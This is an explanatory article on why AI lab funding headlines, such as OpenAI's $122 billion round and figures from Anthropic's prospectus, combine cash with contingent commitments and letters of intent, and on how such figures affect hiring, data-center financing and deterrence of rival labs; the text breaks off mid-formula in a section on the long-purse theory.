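# Why AI Funding Figures Are Inflated, and How They Affect Beliefs About the AI Race

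## What do AI funding headlines count, and when are they inflated?

AI funding figures are the amounts that artificial intelligence companies and their investors give when they announce investments. The largest involve a handful of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The labs turn to investors to pay for the enormous computing capacity needed to train and run these models. Journalists usually report a deal as a single headline figure. That figure often combines cash with promises, some much firmer than others, but many readers assume it is all cash in the bank. Rival labs, forecasters and governments see the same headlines when they judge how fast each competitor can move. If the figures mislead them, they may misjudge the race to build more powerful AI and how much time remains for safety work.

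### The vocabulary of a funding round

A private company raises money in a funding round by creating new shares and selling them to investors at an agreed price. Suppose a company with 900 shares sells 100 new ones at $10 each, raising $1,000. Its pre-money valuation is $9,000, the value of the old shares at the new price. Its post-money valuation, which includes the new shares, is $10,000. Only the $1,000 is money the company can spend. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, most of which nobody traded in the round. It is therefore a poor guide to a lab's war chest, the money others believe the lab has available for competing.

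Even the sum raised may take years to arrive. Investors first make a commitment, a promise to invest that may be non-binding or conditional. They may pay as soon as the round closes or in instalments called tranches. Under a contingent commitment, the investor owes money only if a stated event happens, such as the lab's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market. A letter of intent is weaker still because it states a plan to make a deal, usually without obliging anyone to complete it.

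Some transactions look like fundraising but bring the lab no new cash. When existing holders resell their shares, the buyers' money goes to the sellers. Holders of OpenAI shares did this in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to Reuters' *SoftBank Completes $40 Billion Bet on OpenAI*. Funding totals can also include debt, such as the $42 billion of notes described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These notes cover Anthropic's chip rent and never pay it cash.

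### From cash to ambition

The kinds of money in a headline can be roughly ranked by reliability. Cash already received is the most reliable, because the lab can spend it whatever happens next. Dated tranches, in which the investor owes a fixed sum on a fixed day, come second. Their main risks are that a closing condition is not met or that the investor cannot come up with the money.

Contingent commitments rank lower, and how much lower depends on the event that triggers them. A lab has more control over filing for an IPO, if markets are willing, than over hitting a revenue target or making a scientific breakthrough. Many of these conditions also release money when the lab is already doing well, so funds that a rival assumes the lab has may be missing if the lab stumbles.

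Letters of intent come next. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (Nvidia, 2025). Four months later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the plan was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Stated ambitions come last. These are sums that a company hopes to raise or spend without any agreement behind them. The words "up to" can appear at every level below cash, and they mean that the sum is a maximum.

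A headline figure is inflated when it will lead readers to expect more money than the terms provide, or to expect it sooner or with more certainty. A figure can mislead in just one of these ways. If two announcements include the same $5 billion, adding them together counts that money twice. A sum that depends on an IPO is less certain than the headline suggests, even if all of it is eventually paid. A sum payable over seven months may be reliable, but the company may not have all of it when a rival reads the headline.

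A funding headline can be inflated without anyone lying. When OpenAI (2026) announced its largest round, it wrote in the title that it "raises $122 billion" but in the opening sentence called the money "committed capital," meaning that it had been promised. Readers who skim the announcement, or see only its title on a news feed, will miss that distinction. The Information, a technology news outlet, stressed to its readers that day that the commitments were not necessarily cash.

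Headlines also report large sums that a lab plans to spend, which are different from money it has raised. Amazon announced that its investment in OpenAI came with a $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's cloud contract over eight years. OpenAI agreed to spend that money, so adding it to OpenAI's funds would count an expense as income.

### OpenAI's 2026 round

OpenAI announced the round on February 27, 2026, at $110 billion. Amazon accounted for $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $30 billion each. By the closing on March 31, the total had risen to $122 billion. The additional $12 billion came from a broader group of investors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI, more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks. OpenAI did not count its unused credit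 line of about $4.7 billion in the total.

OpenAI's post-money valuation rose as investors committed more money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Adding $110 billion in commitments gives $840 billion, the post-money figure current in February. Adding $122 billion instead gives the $852 billion that OpenAI announced in March. Both totals count all promised money as paid, including money that investors may never owe. Without Amazon's contingent $35 billion, the same share price would give $817 billion.

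That $35 billion is the least certain part of the round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described it as contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. In a Form 8-K, which listed US companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Amazon (2026) disclosed an equity commitment letter under which a subsidiary agreed to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares, with a guarantee from the parent company. Amazon may buy some or all of the shares early, but two events oblige it to buy. One is a "Mandatory Funding Event." GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found that Amazon had blacked out the definition in the published contract, but press reports suggest that the event may be the achievement of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. If it happens, Amazon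 has five business days to pay.

The other event is an IPO. Once OpenAI has filed confidentially with the SEC and notified Amazon, Amazon must buy all the remaining shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public filing, whichever is later. OpenAI can therefore trigger the payment by deciding to list, which makes the commitment stronger than the word "contingent" might suggest. But it cannot demand the money while it is still private and the undisclosed milestone is unmet, and the commitment expires on December 31, 2028.

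SoftBank's $30 billion was due in three instalments of $10 billion, on April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026, with no comparable trigger. The doubt was whether SoftBank could pay, because it planned to use bridge loans (short-term borrowing that a company later replaces with longer-term finance) and had not closed the financing at the start of March. It signed the loan agreement on March 27, five days before the first instalment was due.

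#### How much cash arrived early

Two estimates of the early cash have circulated, $25 billion and $37 billion. om.co's *$110 Billion in Name Only* (2026), a March 2 blog post based on company filings, gives the lower one. According to the post, no cash was paid on the day of the announcement. Amazon's first $15 billion was due on March 31, subject to closing conditions, and SoftBank's first $10 billion was due a day later. These payments total $25 billion, or 23% of the $110 billion headline figure.

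After the closing, SaaStr, a site for the software industry, put the figure at $37 billion, or 30% of the larger headline of $122 billion. It used the same $15 billion and $10 billion as om.co and added $12 billion from the investors who joined in March, assuming they had paid in full. Both estimates leave out Nvidia's $30 billion entirely, om.co because it found no filing that gave dates or conditions for the payment, and SaaStr because it held that most of the $30 billion was not cash.

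SaaStr's tally wrongly lists the end of the year as OpenAI's deadline for meeting Amazon's conditions. The contract runs to the end of 2028, so the $35 billion is less precarious than the tally suggests.

#### Cash or computing capacity?

According to SaaStr, Nvidia was supplying computing credits, which give access to its systems, in exchange for shares. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's announcement that the deal included 3 gigawatts of dedicated capacity for running models and 2 gigawatts for training them. Gigawatts measure the electric power a data center draws and are used as shorthand for its size. If SaaStr is right, the deal differs materially from a cash investment, because credits can be used to train a model but not to pay salaries or a different chip supplier.

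Nvidia's accounts suggest that it paid for its OpenAI shares in cash rather than computing credits. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the three months to April 26, lists $18.6 billion of cash spent on securities that do not trade on a public market, compared with $0.6 billion a year earlier. Net additions to Nvidia's shareholdings in private companies were $17.9 billion in the same quarter. If Nvidia had received a large block of OpenAI shares in return for computing credits, those additions should have exceeded the cash it paid out, but they were slightly smaller. The gigawatts were more likely capacity that OpenAI planned to buy or rent, partly with money from the round, than Nvidia's form of payment. Money may well flow back to Nvidia this way, and SaaStr is right to point out the circularity, but OpenAI still receives cash first.

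The same report shows that Nvidia's purchases of all private holdings in the quarter came to $18.6 billion, so it cannot have paid OpenAI the full $30 billion at the closing, or even by April 26. If SaaStr's $37 billion figure is right for the other investors, OpenAI had received at most about $56 billion of the $122 billion by late April, even if all of Nvidia's $18.6 billion went to OpenAI.

Nvidia's next quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026) shows net additions of $31.0 billion to its holdings in all private companies over the six months to July 26. OpenAI could have received its full $30 billion only if all the other companies together accounted for about $1 billion, which looks unlikely because Nvidia was also investing in Anthropic and many smaller firms. Nvidia still had $25 billion of outstanding equity commitments to AI model makers and other companies, including $18 billion for the rest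 of its financial year, which ends in January 2027. Some of that may be the rest of OpenAI's $30 billion, but the report does not break the sum down by company.

#### What had arrived by December

SoftBank paid on schedule. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records a $10 billion payment on April 1, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records another on July 1. Both came from the bridge loan. SoftBank financed the last $10 billion with bonds and paid it on October 1, according to *软银完成对OpenAI追加投资最后一笔100亿美元，累计投资达646亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 界面. This payment brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%.

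| Part of the $122 billion | Sum | Terms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first payment | $15 billion | Due March 31, subject to closing conditions | Paid at closing, by SaaStr's count |
| Amazon, remainder | $35 billion | Due on an IPO or an undisclosed milestone | Commitment open until the end of 2028 |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three dated tranches | Paid in full on October 1 |
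| Nvidia | $30 billion | Purchase of shares, dates undisclosed | Amount paid so far undisclosed |
| Other investors | $12 billion | Joined by the closing | Paid at closing, by SaaStr's count |

Without Nvidia's investment and the rest of Amazon's, the total is $57 billion. If Nvidia has paid in full, it is $87 billion. Eight months after the closing, OpenAI had therefore received between 47% and 71% of the headline figure. It could have received more only if Amazon bought shares early or one of Amazon's two triggers occurred.

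The $122 billion figure was inflated in more than one way. It included later SoftBank tranches that OpenAI did not yet have in March but had received by October. The delay probably did OpenAI little harm. SaaStr cites internal projections of $14 billion to $17 billion in losses for 2026, and at that rate $37 billion at closing would last more than two years. A rival who assumed in April that OpenAI already held SoftBank's whole $30 billion was wrong only about the date. A rival who assumed the same of Amazon's $50 billion was counting on an IPO that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised only "at the right time."

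SoftBank's record gave some reason to expect that it would pay. In March 2025 it committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, and SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* announced that it had met the commitment by the end of December. SoftBank itself paid $30 billion, in payments of $7.5 billion and $22.5 billion, and outside co-investors also contributed. Headlines that reported "$40 billion from SoftBank" therefore correctly forecast how much OpenAI would receive, but overstated SoftBank's own contribution by about a third.

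### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a Form S-1, the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. If so, Anthropic still held about 93% of all the money it had raised.

Early on, OpenAI had $25 billion or $37 billion of its $122 billion round, with most of the money still to come, while Anthropic already had most of a sum of similar size. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic's numbers cover its whole history and OpenAI's cover one round in its first days. It doesn't show which lab is richer, only that funding totals of similar size can include very different amounts of money in hand.

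Both Anthropic numbers come from one reader's summary and deserve some caution until someone checks them against the balance sheet. PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, put Anthropic's total capital at $126.8 billion in a report for the second quarter, $14.2 billion less than Mowshowitz's figure. The gap could come from money that arrived later or from a different rule about which instruments count. PitchBook also wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" this capital. That word ordinarily means spent or put to use, which is hard to reconcile with $131 billion on hand, so PitchBook more likely meant capital that investors had put into the company. A forecaster who took the word literally would conclude that Anthropic had used up its money.

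Other funding is conditional. Rijo found an agreement, filed with the prospectus, under which Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot estimate how likely the money is to arrive or when. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), but Anthropic cannot require Google to buy them. Any purchase would reduce the funding left under a linked financing agreement, so adding the $10 billion to that agreement's total would count the same money twice.

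In April 2026, Amazon, which backs both labs, announced $5 billion for Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion more through a facility. In May, Anthropic announced its Series H, a $65 billion round that included $5 billion from Amazon. That $5 billion came out of the April facility, so the same money appeared in two headlines about five weeks apart. By June 30, Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic, and another $15 billion remained available under the facility, with its release dependent on milestones.

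Anthropic disclosed the overlap. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic's statement that the Series H included "$15 billion of previously committed investments from hyperscalers," the largest cloud companies. New commitments in the round therefore came to $50 billion. Similarly, a $30 billion round in February included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised the year before. Each announcement was accurate, but adding up the headline figures would overstate Anthropic's funding by at least $15 billion.

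The largest number attached to the prospectus is money Anthropic has committed to spend on computing capacity, not money it has raised. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, of which at least $110 billion is due to Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes. That is about six times the cash Anthropic is said to hold, so most of the payments will have to come from future revenue or from money investors have not yet promised.

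## How does a large figure help a lab hire staff and secure computing capacity?

Researchers who join an AI lab and companies that build data centers for it both lose if the lab runs out of money. The researchers turn down other jobs and accept part of their pay in shares, which typically become theirs only over several years. The builders borrow heavily to put up buildings that need many years of rent to pay for themselves. Neither group can usually see the lab's accounts, so they look for outward signs that it will last, and a funding announcement is one of the easiest to find.

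The best evidence on hiring gives little support to the idea that inflated funding figures sway recruits more than suppliers, even though recruits have fewer ways to protect themselves. A chip maker or lender with billions at stake can insist on a binding contract or a guarantee from a richer company, while a job applicant mostly has to rely on public information.

### Do job seekers respond to funding news?

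*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an experiment that AngelList Talent, a large job site for startups, ran from February 5 to April 7, 2020. The site added two kinds of small badges to its search results. One marked startups backed by a top-tier venture capital firm and named a famous company that the same firm had backed, as in "Same Investor as Amazon." The other, "Recently Funded," marked startups that had raised money in the past six months.

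AngelList randomly chose which users could see each badge, giving each user a 50% chance, and never showed a false badge. Bernstein and colleagues could therefore compare interest in the same startup with and without its badge. Comparing startups with and without famous investors would have proved little, because good prospects attract both investors and applicants. The sample covered 8,187 users and 15,221 searches.

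When a startup displayed the investor badge, users were 30% more likely to click on it and 67% more likely to apply. Applications rose from about four to about seven per 1,000 search results. The "Recently Funded" badge had no significant effect, alone or with the investor badge, although 82 of the 93 users who left feedback on it called it helpful.

This result is evidence, though not proof, against the idea that news of funding attracts staff by itself. The "Recently Funded" badge appeared in only about 2% of search results, against 7% for the investor badge, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect. The badge also didn't show the amount raised, and a job seeker who ignores the words "Recently Funded" might still notice a figure like $122 billion.

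The investor badge worked better for early-stage startups, which outsiders find harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic are already famous, so another prestigious investor probably adds little to their appeal. A new lab with no product is more like the startups in the experiment, and a round led by well-known investors may help it considerably with recruiting. The badge attracted strong and weak candidates about equally, so the extra applicants were worth having. However, AngelList could not see who was hired, and nearly half of the startups had ten employees or fewer.

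Venture investors disagree about the value of funding news. Bernstein and colleagues cite the venture firm First Round Capital, which argued that the personal finance company NerdWallet missed out on "buzz" because it had never raised money. Another firm, Costanoa Ventures, called it a myth that venture backing brings in many candidates. If First Round is right, the size of a round could matter indirectly, because record-breaking rounds get far more press coverage than ordinary ones.

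There is also some evidence that job seekers respond to a higher displayed number even when the real difference is tiny. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) compares companies with almost the same average score on the employer review site Glassdoor, some of which had their displayed rating rounded up and others rounded down. Job postings from the companies rounded up drew about 3% more views and 7% more applications, and the effect was stronger where job seekers had little other information. An inflated funding figure might work in the same way. But a rating reflects what it is like to work somewhere, which probably matters more to applicants than the size of a funding round.

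### When a high valuation puts recruits off

Labs usually announce a valuation along with the sum raised, and a high valuation makes it harder for a recruit's shares to multiply in value. Suppose someone joins OpenAI with $1 million of shares priced at its $852 billion valuation. For those shares to be worth $10 million, OpenAI's valuation would have to reach about $8.5 trillion. At a startup worth $1 billion, the same gain would require a valuation of $10 billion, which many companies have reached. Issuing new shares along the way would raise both thresholds.

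Headline valuations can also exaggerate how well earlier recruits have done. OpenAI's rose 70%, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. It is fairer to compare the October figure with the March pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which excludes the newly promised money. On that basis, the share price rose by at most 46%, assuming the number of existing shares did not fall in between.

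A high valuation lets a lab make generous stock offers while existing shareholders give up little, since a $1 million grant is a tiny fraction of a company worth $852 billion. If investors will buy employees' shares at a high valuation, as they did in October 2025, staff can also turn part of their pay into cash before an IPO. A lab with a very high valuation therefore probably appeals more to people who want a large, fairly safe package and less to those hoping to get rich from a small stake. The AngelList experiment can't show which group is larger, because its badges gave no valuations.

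### From one announcement to a data center

Securing computing capacity involves more decisions than hiring staff does. A large AI data center needs chips, buildings, loans and electricity, and each supplier wants some assurance that the others will deliver and that the lab will pay.

Nvidia orders chips, memory and networking parts more than a year ahead, often under prepaid contracts that it cannot cancel, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). If a customer then delays or cuts back, Nvidia may have to write off unsold stock. Evidence that a lab has money, or soon will, makes it safer for Nvidia to order parts for that lab's systems.

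The company that will own the data center, either a cloud provider or a property developer, signs a long contract with the lab and borrows against the expected payments. Its lenders want to know whether the lab can pay for the whole period. A recent funding round suggests that the lab can pay for the first few years. Power companies also risk spending years building lines and substations for a site that never opens. They can be more confident once the developer has its loans and a customer.

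The suppliers' announcements then help the lab raise more money. When Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) called computing capacity "the currency of the AI race." When Anthropic raised its Series H in May, it could show investors that it had secured capacity to serve more customers. But it could also show them rapid growth, with revenue in the first half of 2026 up 1,300% on a year earlier, so the Amazon deal may have made little difference to the round.

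This chain is weak because one promise can support several others. A lender may be reassured by a chip maker's investment, and a power company by the loan. Each thinks it has independent evidence that the lab is sound, but both are relying on the same announcement.

The problem is worse when a supplier invests in its own customer. Critics call this circular financing, because the lab can use the supplier's money to buy the supplier's products. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, rejected the label in August 2026. She argued that the leading labs have real customers and that a shortage of computing capacity limits their growth. Anthropic's revenue supports that view. But a lender needs to know whether a particular lab can pay its bills, and strong demand for AI in general does not guarantee that.

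### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In the best-known example of a supplier backing its customer, OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia announced a letter of intent on September 22, 2025. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed." The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. Even if everything had gone to plan, most of the money would have arrived years after the announcement.

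Analysts estimated that the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, five times its maximum possible investment. Its shares rose 4% on the announcement. Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion at the time, so its shareholders gained over $160 billion on paper before it had invested anything under the plan.

The companies had expected to settle the details within weeks, but in December Kress told an investor conference that they still had no definitive agreement. Nvidia had left the deal out of its sales outlook and warned in its quarterly report that there was "no assurance" that the investment would be completed. Careful readers could therefore see that Nvidia, unlike others, was not treating the $100 billion as settled.

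At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled because some people inside Nvidia had doubts. *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's account, according to which Huang had privately stressed that the agreement was non-binding and had criticized OpenAI's business discipline. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" and promised a very large investment. The next day, he said the pledge was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time."

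By March, Huang had said that investing the planned $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI was preparing to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion share of OpenAI's 2026 funding round instead.

Huang was right about the wording of the letter, but anyone who had counted on $100 billion was off by $70 billion. It is harder to tell whether the letter, while it lasted, helped OpenAI secure capacity. In the six weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced large deals with the chip makers AMD and Broadcom and with Amazon's cloud business. Nvidia's backing may have reassured these companies, but so may OpenAI's more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's largest cloud contract, with Oracle, can't have depended on the letter, because the press had reported that contract about two weeks before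 the letter.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia later gave OpenAI a different kind of support, for a data center campus that SoftBank-backed SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described reports of a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, with another $350 billion in chip financing. On August 17, Nvidia (2026) announced a smaller deal, with its guarantee capped at $105 billion. Nvidia would support the land, power supply and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on another 3.75. OpenAI would be the customer for all 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia would be the only supplier of AI computing systems on the site.

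Most of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion may come from the smaller capacity covered. The July figure works out to $25 billion per gigawatt, and the August figure to just under that. The comparison is rough because Nvidia counts only the power available to computing equipment, while the earlier reports may have counted the whole campus's power.

None of Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee goes to OpenAI. Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). It would lose money if OpenAI left and the buildings were worth less than the guaranteed value. The guarantee still helps OpenAI because it makes SB Energy more willing to grant the lease (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*).

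The protection also starts late. In remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research, Kress said the guarantees would take effect in phases, once data centers were ready for service and other conditions were met. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. That fits the schedule in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), which puts the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the planned total, online by 2028. Until a building is ready, its developer and lenders bear the risk of delays.

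The need for a guarantee suggests that OpenAI's funding announcements had not fully reassured its suppliers. OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round less than five months earlier, but it was asking for 20-year leases, and the money from any single round would run out long before then. SB Energy and its lenders wanted the support of a company with much larger profits.

Investors seem to have taken the guarantee more seriously than the earlier letter of intent. Nvidia's market value had risen after the letter, which was a non-binding plan to invest in OpenAI. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial said that July's reports of the guarantee, which made a real liability look likely, had roughly doubled the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years, from 0.40% to 0.82% of the sum insured. He also blamed them for a fall of about $250 billion in Nvidia's market value, according to The Next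 Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. These are one investor's figures, and other news may have contributed.

### OpenAI's smaller spending target

OpenAI's spending pledges also shrank. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030.

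The reset was probably a smaller cut than the 57% difference between the totals suggests, because the two figures cover different periods. The first averages $175 billion a year. If the second covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $120 billion a year, which is 31% less. OpenAI may also have expected much of the original $1.4 trillion to fall due after 2030.

A larger spending pledge can help a lab secure computing capacity while making it harder to raise the money to pay for it. OpenAI therefore had reason to give suppliers and investors different impressions. Chip makers and data center builders could expect years of orders from a $1.4 trillion pledge, but investors would see an enormous bill, especially when Altman expected annualized revenue of only a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. The lower target appeared shortly before OpenAI announced its 2026 round, when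 it needed to convince investors that it could afford its plans.

### Oracle's exposure to OpenAI

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, has staked more on OpenAI's ability to pay than almost any other supplier. Its contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, so OpenAI's entire $122 billion round would cover about two years of payments to Oracle. Oracle has to build the data centers before it can collect the money.

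Oracle's shareholders worried when Nvidia's $100 billion plan fell apart, as would be expected if the plan had been reassuring them. Oracle's shares fell by 9% in the days around Huang's remarks, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia-OpenAI $100B investment talks stall as Jensen publicly walks back the commitment* (2026), a summary of technology news. Oracle put out a statement to separate its dealings with OpenAI from Nvidia's.

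The fall is weak evidence, however, because on February 1, the day Huang spoke, Oracle also announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, partly by selling new shares. That would make each existing share a smaller part of the company and could have lowered the price even without Huang's remarks. The two explanations overlap, since Oracle needed the money largely to build data centers for customers such as OpenAI.

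The doubts came back in November. Oracle wrote on X that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and that media reports to the contrary were wrong. The post appeared one minute after the US stock market closed, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

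When Oracle called the contract "fully funded," it was claiming only that it could pay for construction, not that OpenAI had the money to pay for the contract. Oracle had just completed a $20 billion sale of debt and shares, and some of its funding comes from its own vendors. It does not expect its business to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027. It depends on outside financing until then and needs OpenAI to keep paying after that.

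By its own account, Oracle did not slow down after February. In November it described its campus in Abilene, Texas, as nearly complete and expected to hand over the first Nvidia systems at its next large site within weeks. The signed contract evidently mattered more to its plans than what happened to Nvidia's letter. Shareholders had more reason to react to the letter because they could sell at any time, while Oracle was already committed.

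### Anthropic's minimum payments

Suppliers that don't want to rely on a lab's announcements can ask for guaranteed payments. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that its largest cloud agreements set minimum amounts it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with terms described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

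| Supplier | Sum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
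| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The first three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. The SpaceXAI agreements are much easier to leave, although a headline might present the $120.5 billion in the same way. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under these agreements. After the initial periods, it could end them for about three months' payments, or roughly $9 billion.

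In May, before the filing, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) mentioned a reported agreement to pay Google $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The binding minimum in the filing averages less than $17 billion a year. Zinner warned that the two figures may not cover the same agreements, and Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity built on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. The press figure may therefore have been a reasonable estimate of total spending.

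A binding minimum requires Anthropic to pay a supplier even if it needs less capacity, but it can't ensure that Anthropic will have the money. For that, Anthropic's cash matters more than any announced sum. Sean's figures from the amended filing show $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which confirms Mowshowitz's estimate. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30 across all its computing and infrastructure commitments, so it could pay that year's commitments almost twice over without earning anything.

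Anthropic's funding for later years is less secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a November 10 amendment raised the company's total commitments to $900.9 billion, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Its cash would cover less than a third of that $451.6 billion.

Amazon and Google, which are both suppliers to Anthropic and investors in it, have limited their risk by attaching conditions to their remaining financing. Amazon pays $5 billion each time Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. Google's financing depends on revenue targets. The terms are redacted, but Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, which makes that money more likely to arrive.

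The rest has to come mainly from customers, who have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to business customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years, terms like those its own suppliers have required.

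## Can a large announced sum keep rivals and their backers away?

A funding announcement that reassures suppliers also reaches people considering starting a rival lab and the investors who might back them. If they decide they can't compete with so much money, the lab that announced it gains an advantage without spending any of it. Large announced sums may have made investors warier of lesser-known startups, but they have not stopped famous researchers from raising $1 billion or more for new labs. The startups that stopped trying to build leading models in 2024 seem to have done so mainly because training had become too expensive.

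### How an announcement could put off an investor

Suppose a new lab asks an investor for $1 billion in return for a stake that will be worth $10 billion if the lab succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of success is 10%. The investor estimates the chance at 12% and is ready to sign. Then an established lab announces that it has raised $100 billion, and the investor's estimate falls to 8%. The stake is now worth $800 million on average, so the investor pulls out.

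A large announced sum can deter an investor from backing a rival only if the investor believes the figure. A fund that holds its stakes for ten years loses almost nothing if it mistakes money due in six months for money already received. Mistaking a contingent commitment for cash is more serious, because the company may not have that money during a long competition with its rivals.

The investor also has to expect the established lab to spend the money competing with this newcomer. The entrepreneur Cummings writes in *When Competitors Raise Large Rounds* that startups usually spend what they raise within 12 to 24 months. But a large lab may spend most of what it raises serving its existing customers, which does less harm to a newcomer with a different product.

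Even heavy spending deters a newcomer only if it makes the newcomer expect to lose. That is likely where one company takes the whole market, but Cummings argues that many markets have room for several. Investors can also profit from a startup that loses if a richer rival buys it, and they might even hope for a higher price when the rival has more money.

The last step is for investors to refuse to fund the newcomer. Some may fund it instead, because a record round suggests that other well-informed people see a valuable market.

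### When deterrence needs real money

The simplest economic theory of how wealth deters rivals is the "long purse," which Lester Telser analyzed in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). Suppose an established company has $1,000 and a newcomer has $100. If a price war costs each of them $50 a month, the newcomer runs out of money after two months, when the established company still has $900. A newcomer who foresees this may never enter, so the established company needs only a reputation for having the money, at least until someone tests it.

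The theory doesn't explain why investors would refuse to lend the newcomer enough to survive a price war if it would be profitable afterward. If they were willing to lend, the established company would have no reason to start the war. Telser also pointed out that buying the newcomer can be cheaper for both sides than fighting.

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained in 1990 why investors might not come to the rescue. They often can't tell whether a company did badly because of bad luck, bad management or a rival's attack. To keep managers honest, they make further funding depend on results, and this gives the rival a reason to spoil the results. In simplified form, an attack pays if

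Δ × (g − b) × G > c

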